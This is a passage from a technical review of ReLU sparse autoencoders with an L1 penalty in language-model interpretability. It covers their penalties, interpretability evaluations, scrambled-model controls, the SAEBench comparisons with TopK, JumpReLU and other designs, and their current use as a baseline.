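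Smith and colleagues tried to remove latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens by adding a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. The added term eliminated most of those latents and made reconstructions only slightly worse at a given L0. When they weighted each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires, autoencoders trained with the added term tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU ones, although Gated autoencoders had the best scores at low L0.

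But the researchers were unsure whether this was a real improvement, since the penalty may just split one uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are equally uninterpretable. They noted that the same could be happening in Gated autoencoders. If so, part of L1's apparent advantage in interpretability comes from this splitting.

A ReLU encoder can use a similar term, because the smooth L0 gives firing frequencies a usable gradient. Farrell tried penalising latents that fired more often than a set maximum. This worked to some extent, but no better than the version without the penalty.

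### Tanh returns with a different encoder

Newer penalties for ReLU autoencoders include the adaptive elastic net of Chaudhry and colleagues, which keeps an L1 term. Tanh itself came back in January 2025, when Anthropic published a new training recipe with the penalty

λ Σ tanh(4 f_i‖d_i‖),

where ‖d_i‖ is the length of the latent's decoder column. For a column of length 1, the slope is 3.4 at f = 0.1 but only 0.005 at f = 1, so the penalty is close to a plain count for all but weak latents.

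This time the encoder used JumpReLU, whose output can jump from zero to a positive value. The best response to such a penalty requires that jump. The recipe raises λ gradually over all of training, instead of the first 5%. It also adds a small penalty that gives inactive latents a gradient, which Anthropic found extremely helpful in preventing dead latents. Anthropic had not tested each choice separately and did not report whether the frequent latents had returned.

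Others have since used the combination for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a model from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it with the same factor of 4, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies it to image models. Testing whether the new encoder solved the 2024 problem would require training ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders with the same tanh penalty on the same activations, then comparing how often their latents fire and how easy they are to interpret.

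## How well does the design perform, alone and against its successors?

The two 2023 groups compared their latents with neurons and with directions from older statistical methods, mainly by checking whether people and language models could interpret them. Neither group had a rival autoencoder to test against.

### Latents against neurons, PCA and ICA

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement most. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. A high rating required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text that activates the unit and the next tokens the unit makes more likely. Many neurons seem to respond to a single thing when judged only by their strongest activations, so Jermyn also rated weaker ones, covering 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons in total. The median rating was 12 for latents and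 0 for neurons, so Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The difference is very large, but all the ratings came from one co-author.

Weak activations fitted the explanations less well than strong ones. For example, Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which one Arabic latent fires, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active, and 98% of those on which its value is above 5. One possible reason is that the latent's direction is slightly off, so related features also activate it weakly.

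To test more latents, the group had the language model Claude 2 write an explanation of each one and then use that explanation to predict the latent's values on new text. Claude predicted the values of latents clearly better than those of neurons. In a second test, Claude used the explanations to judge which next tokens a latent makes more likely. Its median accuracy on this test was 74% for latents and 53% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

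The activation scores depend heavily on the choice of text. Half of the examples came from text that activates the latent. Reweighting the examples to match how rarely latents fire in practice brought many scores close to zero, because even a small rate of false positives then outweighs the correct predictions.

Cunningham and colleagues used a similar test, in which GPT-4 wrote the explanations and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations. They compared their latents with single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible.

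The autoencoder's latents scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Latents in late layers may be harder to explain from the text that activates them because their main role is to affect the output, which this test does not measure. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it converges slowly and was run on only about 4 million residual-stream vectors.

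The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

### Why did a scrambled model score higher?

A latent can make sense to a reader because of patterns in the text, even if the language model has learned nothing about them. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the activations of the scrambled model. The results depended on the test:

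| Test | Latents, trained model | Neurons, trained model | Latents, scrambled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Highest | Median of 0 | Lower, with a cluster at 0 |
| Predicting activations | Middle | Lowest median | Highest median |
| Predicting favoured next tokens | 74% | 53% | 50% |

The scrambled model's latents did best at predicting activations because so many of them respond to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Shuffling the weights doesn't prevent this, since each token still enters the model as the same vector every time. Such latents are trivial to explain, and the scrambled model's fired more consistently on their one token, even at their weakest. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher than the scrambled model's, which did about as badly as neurons.

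The mix of latents in a dictionary can determine its median score. Suppose single-token latents score 0.8 in both the trained and the scrambled model, and other latents score 0.5 in the trained model and 0.1 in the scrambled one. If single-token latents make up 30% of the trained model's dictionary and 60% of the scrambled model's, the median is 0.5 for the trained model and 0.8 for the scrambled one. The scrambled model has the higher median even though neither kind of latent is easier to explain there.

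*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in larger models. The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and mostly TopK autoencoders. Each latent's score measured how well a language model, given an explanation of the latent, could judge whether marked tokens in a text activate it. In the largest model, latents from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the token vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that a token no longer had a consistent vector.

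Heap and colleagues write that automated scores separated the trained model from the random one in the 2023 control. This is true of the next-token test, but the appendix by Bricken and colleagues reports that the scores did not separate the two models on the activation test.

The two studies had consistent findings about what the latents respond to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grows from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it stays low, so the latents mostly respond to one or a few tokens.

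*SAEBench* includes a similar check on Pythia-1B, again with TopK autoencoders. The trained model's latents were only slightly easier to explain than those from the same model before training, but much better at identifying concepts such as a text's topic or language. Part of that gap comes from the activations, since a classifier that uses them directly is right 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one.

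A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the language model learned. Tests of how the latents affect the model's output are more informative, because the autoencoder receives no information about that output during training.

### Do the latents matter to the language model?

Cunningham and colleagues ran such a test on a simple task. In the original sentence, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should predict "Bob". In the altered sentence, another name, such as Vanessa, replaces Bob. The aim was to make the model treat the first sentence like the second by changing as few latents as possible:

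1. Run the model on the altered sentence and record the latents at one layer. Call these values f′_i.
2. Run the original sentence up to the same layer. For each latent in a chosen set, add (f′_i − f_i) d_i to the activation vector at the matching token.
3. Let the model finish, and measure how far its predictions are from those for the altered sentence.

An algorithm ranked the latents by usefulness. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the sparse latents needed fewer and smaller changes than PCA directions to bring the predictions equally close to the target. A dictionary trained without the penalty (λ = 0) did not have this advantage, so it came from the penalty and not just from the number of directions. But a larger λ also left the predictions further from the target, however many latents were changed, because the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

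That loss was large enough that using reconstructions at layer 2 alone raised Pythia-70M's perplexity from 25 to 40, the increase mentioned earlier.

Bricken and colleagues report that their main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%, measured against a baseline that removes the MLP layer entirely. They consider these figures too generous because that baseline is especially damaging. In informal experiments, they reached similar percentages by training a language model from scratch with a small MLP.

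An autoencoder can have a high loss recovered and still make the model much worse at predicting text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the largest TopK autoencoder, trained on GPT-4, had a loss recovered of 98.2%. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that the L1 design also worked on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One of their autoencoders had 34 million latents, about 260 times as many as the largest dictionary of 2023, but most of these latents were dead. The TopK autoencoder for GPT-4 had less than half as many latents in total, but more live ones.

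### ReLU against its successors at equal L0

Most comparisons include three successors described in earlier sections. The Gated autoencoder computes separately whether a latent is active and how active it is. TopK keeps only the k largest latents. JumpReLU sets latents below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares TopK with a ReLU autoencoder based on the 2023 design of Bricken and colleagues. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error at the same L0, and at an L0 of 128 its advantage grew with dictionary size. TopK improved the language model's predictions even more than it improved reconstruction error, so two autoencoders with the same error and L0 can differ in how well they preserve the information the model uses.

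For each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment, the researchers also looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream.

Another test used short token patterns to describe what activates each latent. The patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. This suggests that ReLU latents have more stray weak activations, which TopK sets to zero.

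Shrinkage accounts for part of the difference in reconstruction, as the refitting test described earlier showed. But the L1 penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the Gated autoencoder also trains with one and performed about as well as TopK, which doesn't. Much of the ReLU design's disadvantage seems to come from its encoder, which cannot set a latent's threshold and its value separately.

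*AbsTopK* attributes the difference in performance to the penalty it pairs with each encoder, since L0 is closer to the real goal than L1. However, its argument treats the plain ReLU as the case where the L1 penalty approaches zero. This understates what a trained encoder can do, because its biases usually act as thresholds. The argument also doesn't explain why the Gated autoencoder performs so well.

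The gap has not closed in more recent comparisons. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) evaluates several designs with the standard measurements from SAEBench. These are the results for one set of autoencoders:

| Design | L0 | Squared error | Latents that ever fire | Rise in the language model's loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 79 | 3.04 | 75.9% | 0.526 | 92.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 100% | 0.222 | 97.0% |
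| TopK | 40 | 2.50 | 99.9% | 0.339 | 95.4% |
| JumpReLU | 19 | 3.34 | 62.2% | 0.579 | 92.2% |

TopK reconstructs better than ReLU with half as many active latents, and JumpReLU reconstructs nearly as well as ReLU with a quarter as many. ReLU raises the loss by 0.526, which multiplies the perplexity by 1.69, compared with 1.25 for TopK at about the same L0.

### SAEBench, task by task

*SAEBench* compares over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight tasks that go well beyond reconstruction, using one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The ReLU baseline follows Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which makes it stronger than the 2023 version. However, its learning rate of 0.0003 is six times the recipe's default, so more careful tuning might improve its results.

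The main results are for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B:

| Task | What it measures | Result for ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model works with reconstructions | Worst |
| Feature absorption | Whether the main latents for a first letter miss some words | Behind all other designs |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | Behind all other designs |
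| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class leaves other classes intact | Behind all other designs |
| RAVEL | Whether one can change one fact about a city or person without changing others | Behind all other designs |
| Sparse probing | How well a single latent identifies a concept | Best overall, at an L0 above 200 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but little else | About the same as others |
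| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict when a latent fires | Not among its five weak tasks |

Four of the five weak tasks test whether the autoencoder represents separate concepts with separate latents. In the spurious correlation test, for example, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely partly on gender. They then deleted the latents most relevant to gender, usually 20, and tested the classifier on people of both genders in both jobs. If its accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reached 90%, the score would be 10/30, or 0.33. An autoencoder that spreads gender over many latents, or mixes it with profession, gets a low score.

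RAVEL transfers latent values from one city to another. Ideally, the model then gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language.

The good result on sparse probing is less impressive because all the designs score within a narrow range and an L0 above 200 is higher than researchers usually choose. On automated interpretability, *SAEBench* also cites an earlier Anthropic comparison in which most newer designs were about equally good and all beat the standard ReLU autoencoder.

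The benchmark also helps separate the effects of the penalty and the encoder, because p-annealing changes only the penalty and the Gated design mainly changes the encoder. Both beat the ReLU baseline on all five tasks where the baseline was weak, so either change alone helps. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss, but those trained with p-annealing had less absorption.

These rankings may not apply to every language model. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results were similar, but the results on tasks involving specific concepts were quite different. According to the benchmark paper, this is because such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly. On several of the tasks, methods that don't use an autoencoder also beat all seven designs, so the top-ranked autoencoder isn't always the best tool available.

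### Does better reconstruction mean better latents?

At an L0 below 100, the order on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. This order is a poor guide to performance on the other tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders were fifth on the frontier but the best on five of the eight tasks, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. ReLU's rank on the frontier happens to be close to its rank on most of the other tasks. It also came last on the four tests of separating concepts, although it had the best result on sparse probing.

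Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern on artificial data with known features. Matryoshka autoencoders learned the latents that best matched the true features, despite reconstructing the data poorly.

A more radical challenge comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, who prevented the decoder from learning freely. In one version, each decoder column had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With BatchTopK or JumpReLU encoders, these restricted autoencoders explained as much of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder did. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160. Causal editing is the RAVEL task:

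| Decoder columns | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Cosine of at least 0.8 with the start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 with the start | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed at random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't establish whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions. However, a column could learn a great deal under their restriction, which requires it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. For example, a column made of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the direction of a feature perpendicular to it satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Even a limit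 of 0.95 allows a cosine of 0.31.

The version with fixed decoder columns is a cleaner test, although its encoder can still learn. It explains half as much variance as the fully trained version and is clearly worse at causal editing. But its sparse probing score is only 0.05 lower, which suggests that a large enough dictionary will contain some useful detectors whatever its decoder directions are. This is another reason not to put much weight on the ReLU design's good sparse probing result.

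The experiment shows that a newer encoder, even with a handicapped decoder, can match the ReLU autoencoder's reconstruction quality. Better reconstruction by a newer design therefore does not prove that its dictionary is closer to the language model's features.

### Who still uses the L1 design?

Few researchers who want the best available autoencoder now choose the ReLU design with an L1 penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art in 2025, and both Gemma Scope and Anthropic's 2025 recipe use JumpReLU.

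Researchers most often use the design as a baseline. The open-source library dictionary_learning, which *SAEBench* and Korznikov and colleagues used, can train it alongside its successors. The SAEBench collection includes ready-made ReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, so a researcher with a new design can compare it with L1 without training a baseline. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also included L1 autoencoders in their 2026 benchmark on artificial data.

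The design remains useful for small experiments on sparsity itself, where simplicity matters more than small gains in reconstruction quality. Heap and colleagues switched from TopK to L1 autoencoders to study why random networks produce interpretable latents. They trained the L1 autoencoders on artificial sparse data, on word vectors, and on the outputs of a small random network given these inputs. The random network's outputs were easier to reconstruct sparsely than the word vectors, so a network can make its activations look sparser without any training.

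*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* and *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, two applied papers from 2026 discussed earlier, also trained ReLU autoencoders to analyse fine-tuning and a language model with 7 billion parameters.

*Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on data selection, also applied the design to image models. It trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on activations from the vision model DINOv3. All of them used the Matryoshka training objective, and the ReLU version added an L1 penalty. Its L0 was about 7 with λ = 0.1 and about 151 with λ = 0.01. The TopK versions had an L0 of exactly 16 or 32, set in advance, so neither ReLU run can be compared with them at equal sparsity.
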